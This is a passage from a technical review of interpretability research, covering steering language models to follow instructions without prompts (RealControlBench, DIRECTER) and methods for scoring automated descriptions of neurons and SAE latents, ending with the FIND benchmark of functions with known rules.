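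Such a strong intervention could easily ruin the text, so DIRECTER checks every new token. It accepts the steered model's first choice only if the unsteered model gives that token at least half the probability it gives its own first choice. Otherwise, it halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If no version passes, it uses the unsteered prediction. On IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B met every constraint on 78.8% of prompts with DIRECTER, up from 73.5%.

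Kang and Kim also gave the model mathematical word problems with a required answer format. PASTA, an earlier method that suppresses attention to everything except the instruction, raised compliance with the format from 79.2% to 98.9% but lowered the share of correct answers from 82.7% to 62.7%. DIRECTER reached 99.1% on format and 86.9% on correctness. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt did about as well, at 98.9% and 87.1%.

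These scores measure how useful the extra emphasis is. They are weak evidence that the model's representation of an instruction has been isolated, because the instruction is still in the prompt. DIRECTER's check also relies on the unsteered model already being likely to follow the instruction. If the prompt didn't ask for lowercase, the unsteered model would presumably give a capital letter such a high probability at the start of its answer that the check would reject anything else.

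### Paired prompts with one instruction between them

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tests steering in five areas, one of which is instruction following. It again leaves the instruction out of the prompt. The instruction-following part has five constraints: write only in lowercase, answer in exactly one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!"

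The questions come from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. For each constraint, Cai and colleagues took 100 questions and made two prompts from each, one with the instruction appended and one without. They recorded activations at the last token before the model's answer. They then steered the model on 200 other questions without the instruction.

Four of the methods add one direction at one layer, taken from the average difference between the paired prompts, PCA on the activations, PCA on the paired differences, or the weights of a linear probe. A fifth uses an SAE latent and was available only for Gemma. The last, inference-time intervention (ITI), trains a probe on every attention head and steers the 48 heads whose probes are most accurate.

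A reply has to pass two checks. A program verifies the constraint, and then Qwen3-8B, which is given the question and the reply but not the instruction, judges whether the reply is coherent and answers the question adequately. If the instruction is to write only in lowercase, for example, both lowercase nonsense and a good answer with one capital letter fail.

### From lowercase to a fixed closing sentence

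Averaged over the five constraints, prompting succeeded 89.9% to 95.6% of the time, depending on the model. The best internal method reached 28.0% to 39.3%, and the unsteered models 0.5% to 3.2%. So the directions do have an effect, but the averages conceal how unevenly it is spread. Each cell below gives the success rate in percent without steering, with the best steering method for that constraint, and with prompting:

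| Constraint | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | 0 / 89.5 / 97.5 | 0 / 82.5 / 90 | 0 / 89 / 88.5 |
| One sentence | 0 / 71 / 94 | 0 / 29 / 93 | 0 / 13 / 86 |
| No commas | 0 / 31 / 95 | 2.5 / 33 / 91 | 1.5 / 63.5 / 92.5 |
| Question at the end | 16 / 15.5 / 94 | 0 / 3.5 / 89 | 1 / 6 / 89 |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | 0 / 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 0 / 91.5 | 0 / 0 / 93.5 |

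On the lowercase instruction, steering came close to prompting, and on Gemma it did equally well. On the fixed-ending instruction, every internal method scored 0% on every model. Steering Qwen to end with a question did slightly worse than not steering it, because the unsteered model already ended 16% of its answers with one.

The SAE's scores were the most uneven. On Gemma, its latents scored 84.5% on lowercase and at most 5% on any other instruction, so lowercase accounts for most of its 19.2% average. This also qualifies He and colleagues' conclusion about single latents. One latent was useless for French translation but nearly enough for lowercase, so the number of latents needed seems to depend on the instruction.

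The ranking of methods also differs from AxBench's. Linear probes were among the worst at steering on AxBench, but on RealControlBench they had the highest average on both Qwen and Llama. A direction-finding method's steering performance on one task is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

### How the steering settings were chosen

RealControlBench tested the methods that add a single direction at three layers and five strengths, which makes 15 settings per constraint. According to its appendix, the setting kept was the one with the highest success rate on the same 200 questions used for the reported score. Prompting had no such selection, so the procedure favors steering.

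The advantage is probably small. If all 15 settings had a true success rate of 35% and their errors were independent, the best would score around 41% by chance. The settings actually differ in quality and share the same questions, which should reduce the effect of luck. A few points can't explain the gap between steering and prompting, which is more than 55 points on every model. The selection also makes the zeros more convincing, since a score of 0% means that none of the settings worked even once in 200 attempts.

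The range of settings may have limited steering's performance, however. The smallest strength adds a vector half as long as the activation, which is a large change at every token. That strength was the best one for lowercase in every method that added a single direction, and for nearly all of the settings reported for question endings. A smaller strength might have done better, and leaving Qwen unsteered beat every setting on question endings. The layers tested were also far apart (9, 18 and 27 in Qwen3-8B).

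The success rates combine both checks, so a low rate could mean that a method failed to follow the constraint or that it followed it in a bad answer. The judge, Qwen3-8B, is also one of the three models tested. But prompted answers from all three models passed the same judge at least 86% of the time on every constraint, so an unreasonable judge is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

### Why an exact ending may be harder than lowercase

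Cai and colleagues do not establish why the constraints differ so much, but one plausible reason is timing. The lowercase constraint applies at every token, so a constant push towards lowercase letters is always appropriate. The fixed ending applies only at the end of the answer, where the model must write three particular words and then stop. A constant push towards "Hope this helps!" would be wrong nearly everywhere, and a push weak enough to leave the answer intact might be too weak to produce the sentence at the end. The ending also has to be exact, whereas a lowercase answer can use any words.

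This is an inference, but some of Heyman and Vandeputte's results support it. Besides AxBench, they tested their methods on Stolfo and colleagues' format constraints, leaving the instruction out of the prompt. Across four models, steering with a fixed vector, trained to make compliant answers more likely, succeeded 11% to 19% of the time, compared with 7% to 12% for no steering. Success rose to between 55% and 66% when the method used the same training objective and layer but computed the steering strength from each token's activation. Prompting scored 62% to 86%.

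They ran both versions at a default strength, so tuning might have improved the fixed vector. Fixed vectors at every layer did much better, at 37% to 69%. Still, the comparison suggests that choosing when to steer is a large part of following these instructions. It also limits how far RealControlBench's results apply to steering in general, because all its methods steer with a strength that doesn't adjust from moment to moment.

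Heyman and Vandeputte trained their method to imitate the activations of a prompted model, but the fit barely improved for several kinds of instruction. This suggests that no single direction per layer reproduces what the prompt does in those cases. Five of the twelve kinds also need an argument, such as the number of sections to write, and one direction for "multiple sections" cannot specify whether to write two or three. With those five excluded, their strongest method beat prompting on three of the four models.

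Where researchers read the activations may also matter. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the source of the direction. On tasks such as mentioning dogs, using emoji or refusing a request, directions taken from the end of a prompt, just before the answer, succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 20% for directions averaged over answers that already showed the behavior. They conclude that a good source is a state in which the model is about to produce the behavior, and that a state from which researchers can read the behavior won't necessarily help them cause it.

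RealControlBench takes activations from just before the answer. By this standard, that is a good place for the lowercase instruction, but it may be the wrong place for an instruction to end with a fixed sentence, because the model is about to write its opening words. Ye and colleagues did not test fixed endings, but their result suggests trying activations from just before the closing sentence.

Steering early in an answer can still affect its end. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes a single token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering at every token and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It also worked for instructions about the format of a final answer that comes after a stretch of reasoning. The effect can persist through the altered activations,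 which later tokens attend to, and through the words the model has already written.

So the position of the closing sentence can't fully explain the zeros. Steering at every token may contribute, and Zhu and Zhu's approach would be natural to try on the fixed ending.

Prompting also has the advantage that the model can attend to the instruction at every later token. Cai and colleagues derive conditions under which this access makes a prompt more effective than any steering vector of comparable size. Their proof covers an intervention at one token, whereas their experiments intervene repeatedly, and they do not regard it as a validated explanation of the gap.

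### Gains that do not carry over

The benchmark's other areas show that steering can improve a model's first step in a task without improving the rest. In the tool-use test, a model has to call a tool, ask for missing information or explain that it lacks the right tool. With PCA steering, Qwen chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for prompting. But when the user then supplied whatever had been missing, the steered model completed the sequence in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 24.5% for prompting. The steering stayed on during this second turn, so it may have kept pushing the model to ask questions after the user had answered. In mathematics, all five internal methods raised Qwen's accuracy on held-out problems from the dataset that supplied the directions, by up to 2.9 points, but none raised it on problems from the AMC 2023 competition. Four of the five helped on AIME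 2024, though that test has only 30 problems. When the aim was shorter reasoning, a linear-probe direction shortened Llama's reasoning by 22.8% but lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%.

### A direction can encode an instruction without enforcing it

The ITI results show most clearly that probes can detect an instruction even when steering fails to make the model follow it. For the fixed ending, probes on 650 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads perfectly distinguished prompts with the instruction from prompts without it, on 40 validation examples. Steering 48 of those heads never produced the ending. For lowercase, probes on 745 heads were perfect and ITI's success rate was also 0%, although every method that added a direction at a whole layer succeeded more than 80% of the time. A usable direction therefore existed for lowercase, but choosing heads by probe accuracy failed to find it.

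Cai and colleagues suspect that the probes relied on superficial cues, such as the wording of the instruction. In the paired prompts, every positive example ends with an extra sentence that no negative example has, so a probe can succeed by detecting that there is an instruction, whatever it asks for. The average difference between the prompts has the same problem, because it includes anything that changes when someone appends a request. Comparing prompts with two different instructions would better isolate what is specific to one of them.

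It is therefore hard to judge the direction from a score of 0% on the fixed ending. The direction may represent only the presence of an instruction, in which case it would be a mistake to name it after this one. Or it may represent the right instruction, but in a form that constant steering cannot use to produce the sentence at the right time. The model may also keep no lasting summary of the instruction, and instead attend to the words in the prompt when it reaches the end of its answer. Deleting those words would then remove the information the model normally uses, and no direction extracted before the answer would be enough to replace it.

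The reverse experiment, leaving the instruction in the prompt and removing the direction from the activations, would help to separate these possibilities. If the model then stopped adding "Hope this helps!" but still answered well and obeyed other instructions, it must have been using the direction to follow this instruction, even though the direction alone could not produce the sentence. RealControlBench tests only whether adding a direction is enough to produce the behavior.

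The same experiment would be useful where steering succeeds. For lowercase, every method that added a single direction did best at the latest of the three layers tested. Adding a direction that late in the network might simply make lowercase tokens more likely, which would produce a high score even if the model doesn't use that direction when a prompt asks for lowercase.

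## Tests of written descriptions of neurons

The concepts in AxBench were labels that language models had written for latents, and many described the latents poorly. Researchers can test a label before relying on it. If a neuron is correctly described as responding to "days of the week", it should activate on "Thursday" and not on "pizza", and changing it may also change what the model writes about days. Researchers can check descriptions of artificial functions, such as those in FIND, against a known rule, but in a trained network they can only check a description against what the neuron does.

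### From five excerpts to a sentence

Most descriptions come from some version of the procedure that OpenAI published in 2023. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps for GPT-2 XL. The researchers run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and record every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they give GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens and their activations. GPT-4 then writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers.

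GPT-4 therefore receives 320 tokens out of about 3.8 million, all from places where the neuron was most active. OpenAI used these excerpts because neurons activate rarely, so random excerpts would mostly contain activations of zero, and because it found that excerpts with strong activations produced better descriptions. But a description written this way can only be a guess about the rest of the neuron's behavior.

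### Simulation scoring

Simulation scoring correlates a neuron's real activations on some new text with those that another language model, the simulator, predicts from the description.

Suppose the description is "days of the week", and the neuron in fact activates on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". On an invented sentence of eight tokens, the numbers might be:

| | Class | is | on | Wednesday | , | not | Thursday | . |
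|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The averages are 1 and 2.5. Writing a for the real activations, p for the predicted ones and a bar for an average, the correlation is

Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²) = 60 / √(56 × 150) ≈ 0.65

If the neuron had also activated on "Thursday", but only at half strength, the score would be 0.93. Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so predicting 5 instead of 10 for both days would not change the score.

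OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, though most of these were not very interesting and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Lee and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. GPT-4's descriptions averaged 0.12 on randomly chosen neurons and 0.23 on neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's original run. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, replacing the long list of activations in the examples with plain text and a short list of the strongest tokens raised the average on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. The layout made no significant difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

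A low score can mean that the description is bad or that the neuron has no short description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) object to description-based scores for this reason in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that the neurons were a large part of the problem. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability* that the researchers started from random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted each one to better fit its current description. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain may come from optimizing the score itself.

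Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two scores that need less. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given the description and texts with certain tokens marked, and it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Later work has widely adopted these scores, and SAEBench uses a score of this kind to compare SAEs.

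### All and only the text that the description names

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats a description as a claim that the neuron activates on every string the description covers and on no others. It tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% by score.

The researchers used two sets of sentences to test each neuron's description. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, and the researchers tested whether the neuron activated on these sentences. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest.

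The results use two standard measures:

Precision = share of the strings covered by the description that activate the neuron

Recall = share of the strings that activate the neuron that the description covers

For descriptions that GPT-4 had rated as excellent, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. This means that, on average, the neurons failed to respond to 36% of what their descriptions named, and half of what they did respond to was something else. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, for names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, activated on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking". The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired neurons with descriptions at random, so the descriptions do contain real information.

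The test is strict in counting any activation above zero, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the strongest activations only. Some of the missing recall may therefore be weak activity that OpenAI never set out to describe. Weak activity can't explain the errors in precision, because a neuron that stays at zero on "Thursday" is not a detector for days of the week.

These descriptions could have scored above 0.8 because OpenAI computed the score on ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "years 2000 and 2001", the description's precision is 50%. But the score can fall only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, that will happen about 0.5% of the time.

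Combining neurons with similar descriptions worked only slightly better than combining random ones. A linear probe trained on 16 neurons with similar descriptions to predict whether a string fit reached an F1 of 0.73, up from 0.60 with one neuron. A probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, up from 0.29 with one.

Some of the errors come from the wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to decide what is "related to" pizza. Another common form is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which does not make clear whether a question mark should count. The paper suggests that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) develops a structured language of this kind for descriptions.

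### Changing the neuron

A neuron could activate on exactly the text that matches its description and still have no effect on the model's output. The second half of *Rigorously Assessing* therefore uses interchange interventions. If a neuron represents years, setting it to its value on "The year after 2000 is" while the model runs on "The year after 2023 is" should produce 2001.

The experiments covered numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which together account for about 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. Because a single neuron rarely has much effect, the researchers swapped groups. They ranked the neurons by how confidently OpenAI's procedure had assigned them the concept and swapped the top 1%, then the top 6%, and so on up to the whole layer. For comparison, they swapped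 groups of the same size, chosen either at random or by how well the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test inputs.

On most tasks, the neurons with matching descriptions changed the model's answers about as often as random ones. They did better than random neurons only for numbers, where they still did far worse than the neurons that tracked the concept. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept had about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. No single neuron changed the model's behavior in the predicted way on any task.

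That last result is mostly evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis, since even a perfectly described neuron could be one of hundreds that share a function. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the descriptions. Groups of the same size had a causal effect when the researchers chose them by activation, so the descriptions failed to identify neurons that mattered.

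OpenAI had also devised a causal score, called ablation scoring, but used it little because of its cost. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula. The researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how far the model's output probabilities move, D_sim. They then do the same with the neuron fixed at its average, which gives D_mean. The score is

1 − D_sim / D_mean

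so it is 1 if the predictions serve the model as well as the real activations, and 0 if they are no better than a constant. This measures whether the simulator's errors matter to the model. It does not establish what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might make the next word start with a capital or might count sentences. The description "periods" would get full marks in either case.

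### A description as a prediction

Researchers score descriptions with simulators, crowd workers, labeled images and generated text, and the results look hard to compare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 of these scoring methods into one framework. The neuron's activations on n inputs form a vector a. A second vector c has a 1 for each input that contains the described concept and a 0 for each that doesn't, or a number in between if the labels are uncertain. Every score is a function of a and c. The methods differ in the function, in who or what supplies c, in whether each entry stands for a whole input or a single token, and in which inputs they use.

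If a also contains only zeros and ones, precision is a · c divided by the number of ones in c, and recall is a · c divided by the number of ones in a. Many papers show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the description fits them. This evaluation is weaker than it looks because it measures only recall and leaves out other images that fit the description.

A rare concept makes the differences easy to see. Suppose a neuron activates, always at the same strength, on the ten texts about herons in a collection of 10,000. Here is how four descriptions would score:

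| Description | Texts it covers | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herons | the right 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Birds | 100, including the right 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.991 | 0.31 |
| Herons in flight | 5 of the right 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.9995 | 0.71 |
| Swans | 10 others | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.998 | 0.00 |

Recall is the same for the correct description, "herons", as for the broader "birds", and precision is the same for "herons" as for the narrower "herons in flight". Accuracy, the share of texts on which the description and the neuron agree, is high for all these descriptions because the neuron is inactive and the description doesn't apply on nearly all texts. It is even higher for "swans", which is completely wrong, than for "birds". Only correlation is clearly lower for every wrong description than for "herons".

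A correlation score penalizes an overly broad description only if the sample of texts is representative. Suppose a neuron responds to herons and is tested on five heron texts and five random ones, as in OpenAI's scoring. About 96% of the time, the random texts will include no other bird, so the descriptions "birds" and "herons" will get the same correlation.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into two sanity checks. Both start with the labels c for the concept that best describes a neuron. The missing labels test changes a random half of the ones to zeros, to simulate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test changes random zeros to ones until there are twice as many ones, to simulate a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests. They counted any decrease of more than 0.001 on a scale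 from 0 to 1, which is a lenient threshold.

They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
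| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |

Only five of the 18 metrics clearly passed: the top three in the table, cosine similarity, and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. Most failures came from rare concepts. When a concept appeared in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall detected the extra labels. The failures on rare concepts matter a great deal for SAEs, because their training pushes latents to activate rarely.

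Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories, such as "birds", in place of random extra labels, because a real description that is too broad covers related things. The results were nearly identical. They also checked the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer, by measuring how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.66, slightly below recall. Cosine similarity came second, but it is risky to use alone because it is sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

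A metric that fails a test can still be useful. Precision and recall each fail on their own, but F1, which combines them, passes. The problem is that many papers report only precision or only recall.

### Neurons with several meanings

Suppose the heron neuron also activates a little less strongly on ten texts about invoices. Its five top excerpts may all be about herons, in which case GPT-4 will write "herons". Scoring this description on other top excerpts won't expose the mistake, because they are about herons too. Generating new text about herons won't expose it either, because that text does activate the neuron. Only a sample that includes the neuron's weaker activations will reveal the texts about invoices.

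Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic neuron as a detector for one concept or another, so a description of only one is too narrow. If the neuron responded equally strongly to both, "herons" would have a recall of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.71, the same as "herons in flight" in the table. Evaluations that generate text from a description will miss this, because the generated text can't contain concepts that the description leaves out.

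Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI reported scores on top and random excerpts partly to see how well the method would work if polysemanticity were solved. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the scores a poor basis for trusting a description of an actual neuron.

One remedy is a longer description. Linear Explanations, a method for vision models, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat". In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran an automated comparison on ResNet-50, an image classifier. For the version of Linear Explanations trained on image labels, the correlation rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with an average of 4.4. With each added concept, the description becomes harder to read and takes more work to check.

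### Asking people about more than the top images

Computing a correlation over a whole dataset requires a judgment about every input. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the same study, estimates that having crowd workers label 50,000 images for one description of one neuron costs about $600. A small random sample will often miss a rare concept entirely. If one image in a thousand shows a heron, more than 80% of random samples of 180 images will contain no heron.

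The study therefore uses importance sampling. SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, estimates with little compute which images contain the concept. The researchers favor images for which the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate are both far from average, because these affect the correlation most. They spread the other 20% of the sampling probability evenly across all images. To correct the resulting bias, they weight each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under their scheme. This cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

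Mistakes by raters are the other problem. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, raters were wrong about 23% of the time, so for a rare concept most of the "yes" answers would be false. The researchers use Bayes' rule to combine the answers. Suppose 5% of images contain the concept and three raters all say yes. The probability that it is really there is

0.77³ × 0.05 / (0.77³ × 0.05 + 0.23³ × 0.95) ≈ 0.66

With two yeses and one no, the probability that the concept is present drops to 0.15, although a majority vote would count it as present. Using SigLIP's prediction for each image instead of the flat 5% improves the estimates further. Together with the sampling, this reduced the cost of the full study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

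That paid for 1,000 descriptions, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two vision models. Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per neuron, scored highest, but the best average correlations were only about 0.2. Two recent methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is because those methods look only at the most activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron.

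SigLIP has a lot of influence here because it guides the sampling, supplies the starting probabilities, and provided the labels from which the winning method, Linear Explanations, learned. In the 2025 version, the average correlation for Linear Explanations on one model was 0.24 with SigLIP's starting probabilities and 0.15 with flat ones. Linear Explanations still came first on both models with flat probabilities, so SigLIP's part in combining the ratings does not explain the ranking, though the absolute scores are less certain.

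### What a latent responds to and what it promotes

All the scores in Oikarinen and colleagues' framework compare a description with the inputs that activate a neuron. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a description should also cover the neuron's effect on the model's output. One of their examples activates on text about business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these two facts suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

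They score each half separately. For the input-based test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. For the output-based test, they turn up the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", and do the same with each of two randomly chosen features. An LLM judge then picks which of the three sets of text matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

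They compared descriptions written from top examples with two kinds written from effects on the output. One kind uses the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, as Arad and colleagues' output score does. The other uses the tokens that become more likely when the feature is turned up on random text. Across SAE latents and neurons from several models, descriptions from top examples generally did better on input tests and those from output effects on output tests, with gaps of up to 30 points. Descriptions written from both kinds of evidence usually did better than those written from either alone.

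Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 latents by hand, using only latents that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents, described different aspects that fit together for 23%, and had no clear connection for 13%. For the remaining 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one. These differences help explain why a latent in AxBench could detect the concept in its label but fail to make the model write about it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on intervention.

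Both of their tests are easy to pass. The input-based test requires only a difference in averages, so the heron neuron would pass with the description "herons in flight", and might pass with "birds". In the output-based test, a vague description can pass if the two random features are about something unrelated. The pass rates are useful for comparing methods, but a description can pass without being accurate.

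Researchers can also describe a latent from its outputs without first finding text that activates it. Some latents never activate on the text that researchers have tried, and many researchers treat these as dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents from Gemma-2 2B and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the running sum between layers and 9% of those in MLP layers. For most of the latents that activated, a prompt with a start marker and one token was enough.

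### Good descriptions of networks that have learned nothing

If description scores measure what a network has learned, they should fall sharply for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several versions with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Llama-3.1-70B wrote descriptions for 100 latents per SAE and scored them by fuzzing.

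At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher, which agrees with an earlier result on one-layer models.

This seems to happen because a random network still passes on the identity of each token. An SAE can therefore find latents for single words, and a description like "the word *stop*" is correct for such a latent. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

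So the descriptions of random networks were not necessarily wrong, but a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend using a random network as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are. The effect may depend on the data, since other researchers found that SAEs recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

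### Scores that don't depend on the description

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the pipeline that writes and scores the descriptions account for most of the variance in the scores. This is a reason not to compare scores from different papers unless they used the same set-up.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many latents in one SAE can share a description. Detection scores each latent separately, so a description that fits a whole group can score well for every member without distinguishing them. Researchers who keep the highest-scoring description may even favor generic ones. They could address this by testing each description on text that activates the latent's neighbors, much as AxBench uses hard negatives.

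When new descriptions are scored against old ones, any errors in the old ones count as correct. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a latent directly from its dictionary entry and measures agreement with filtered descriptions from Neuronpedia. The paper acknowledges that this measures consistency, not correctness.

The most awkward result is from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026), which examined fuzzing data for 50 latents and found that simple rules about the position and number of marked tokens beat the scorer, Llama-3.1-70B, without using the description. Researchers often cut excerpts so that the strongest activation is in the middle, so a mark there would probably be correct whatever the latent responds to. Heap and colleagues used the same scorer and kind of test, but their noise control stayed near chance, so cues like these probably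 can't explain their result.

Giving the scorer another latent's description would show how much of a score comes from such cues. *Rigorously Assessing* included a control like this in 2023. Mismatched descriptions got an F1 score of 0.00, which is a good reason to trust the 0.56 for the real ones.

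## FIND, a test of describing functions whose rule is known

Tests on a real neuron can show that its description is wrong, but they don't supply the correct one. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore replace the neuron with a function whose rule they wrote themselves. The method being tested can run the function on inputs but has no access to the rule. The testers then check the method's description against the rule.

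### Numbers, strings, concepts and facts

FIND (Function Interpretation and Description) has 2,275 functions of four types:

| Type | Number | Simple example | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | x becomes ax + b | noise, a corrupted interval, two functions added or multiplied |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" becomes "elppa" | 70% combine operations, such as replacing a letter and then capitalizing |
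| Entity | 200 | returns a high value for words about plants | 60 respond to either of two concepts |
| Relation | 75 | a country becomes its capital | 50 return "undefined" for some inputs, such as countries in Asia |

The harder versions imitate complications in trained networks. For example, an entity function that responds to both winter sports and plants resembles a polysemantic neuron. About 15% of the numeric functions have random noise added to their output, another 15% return noise around their average value on part of the number line, and a further 15% are approximated by a small neural network.

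Most of the numeric functions and all the string functions are ordinary code. The entity and relation functions are prompts to Vicuna-13B, an open language model. An entity function prompts Vicuna to output 1 if a word is related to a given concept and 0 if it isn't. The function returns p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna assigns to 1 and 0.

### Twenty-five words about road transport

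Schwettmann and colleagues also introduced an interpretability agent, a language model that chooses its own experiments on a function and revises its hypothesis as results come in. In one published run, GPT-4 investigated an entity function for "road transport". The prompt described the function only as one that takes words and returns a value between 0 and 1 reflecting their association with some concept.

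| Round | High or middling outputs | Outputs close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | airplane, love, hate, happiness, sadness |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

One of the six common words in the first round happened to be a road vehicle. After the second round, GPT-4 guessed that the concept had to do with transport. It ruled out boats in the third round and compared road vehicles with air, sea and space vehicles in the fourth. It concluded that the function selects ground transportation vehicles.

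This is close but not exactly right. The low value for "train" suggests that "ground transportation" is too broad. "Vehicles" may also be too narrow, because GPT-4 never tried a word like "highway" or "traffic".

### Code, exact strings and a choice of three

For numeric functions, the agent writes code g that should reproduce the real function f. The code succeeds if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

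where E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128. For string functions, the code's output has to match the real output exactly on test inputs.

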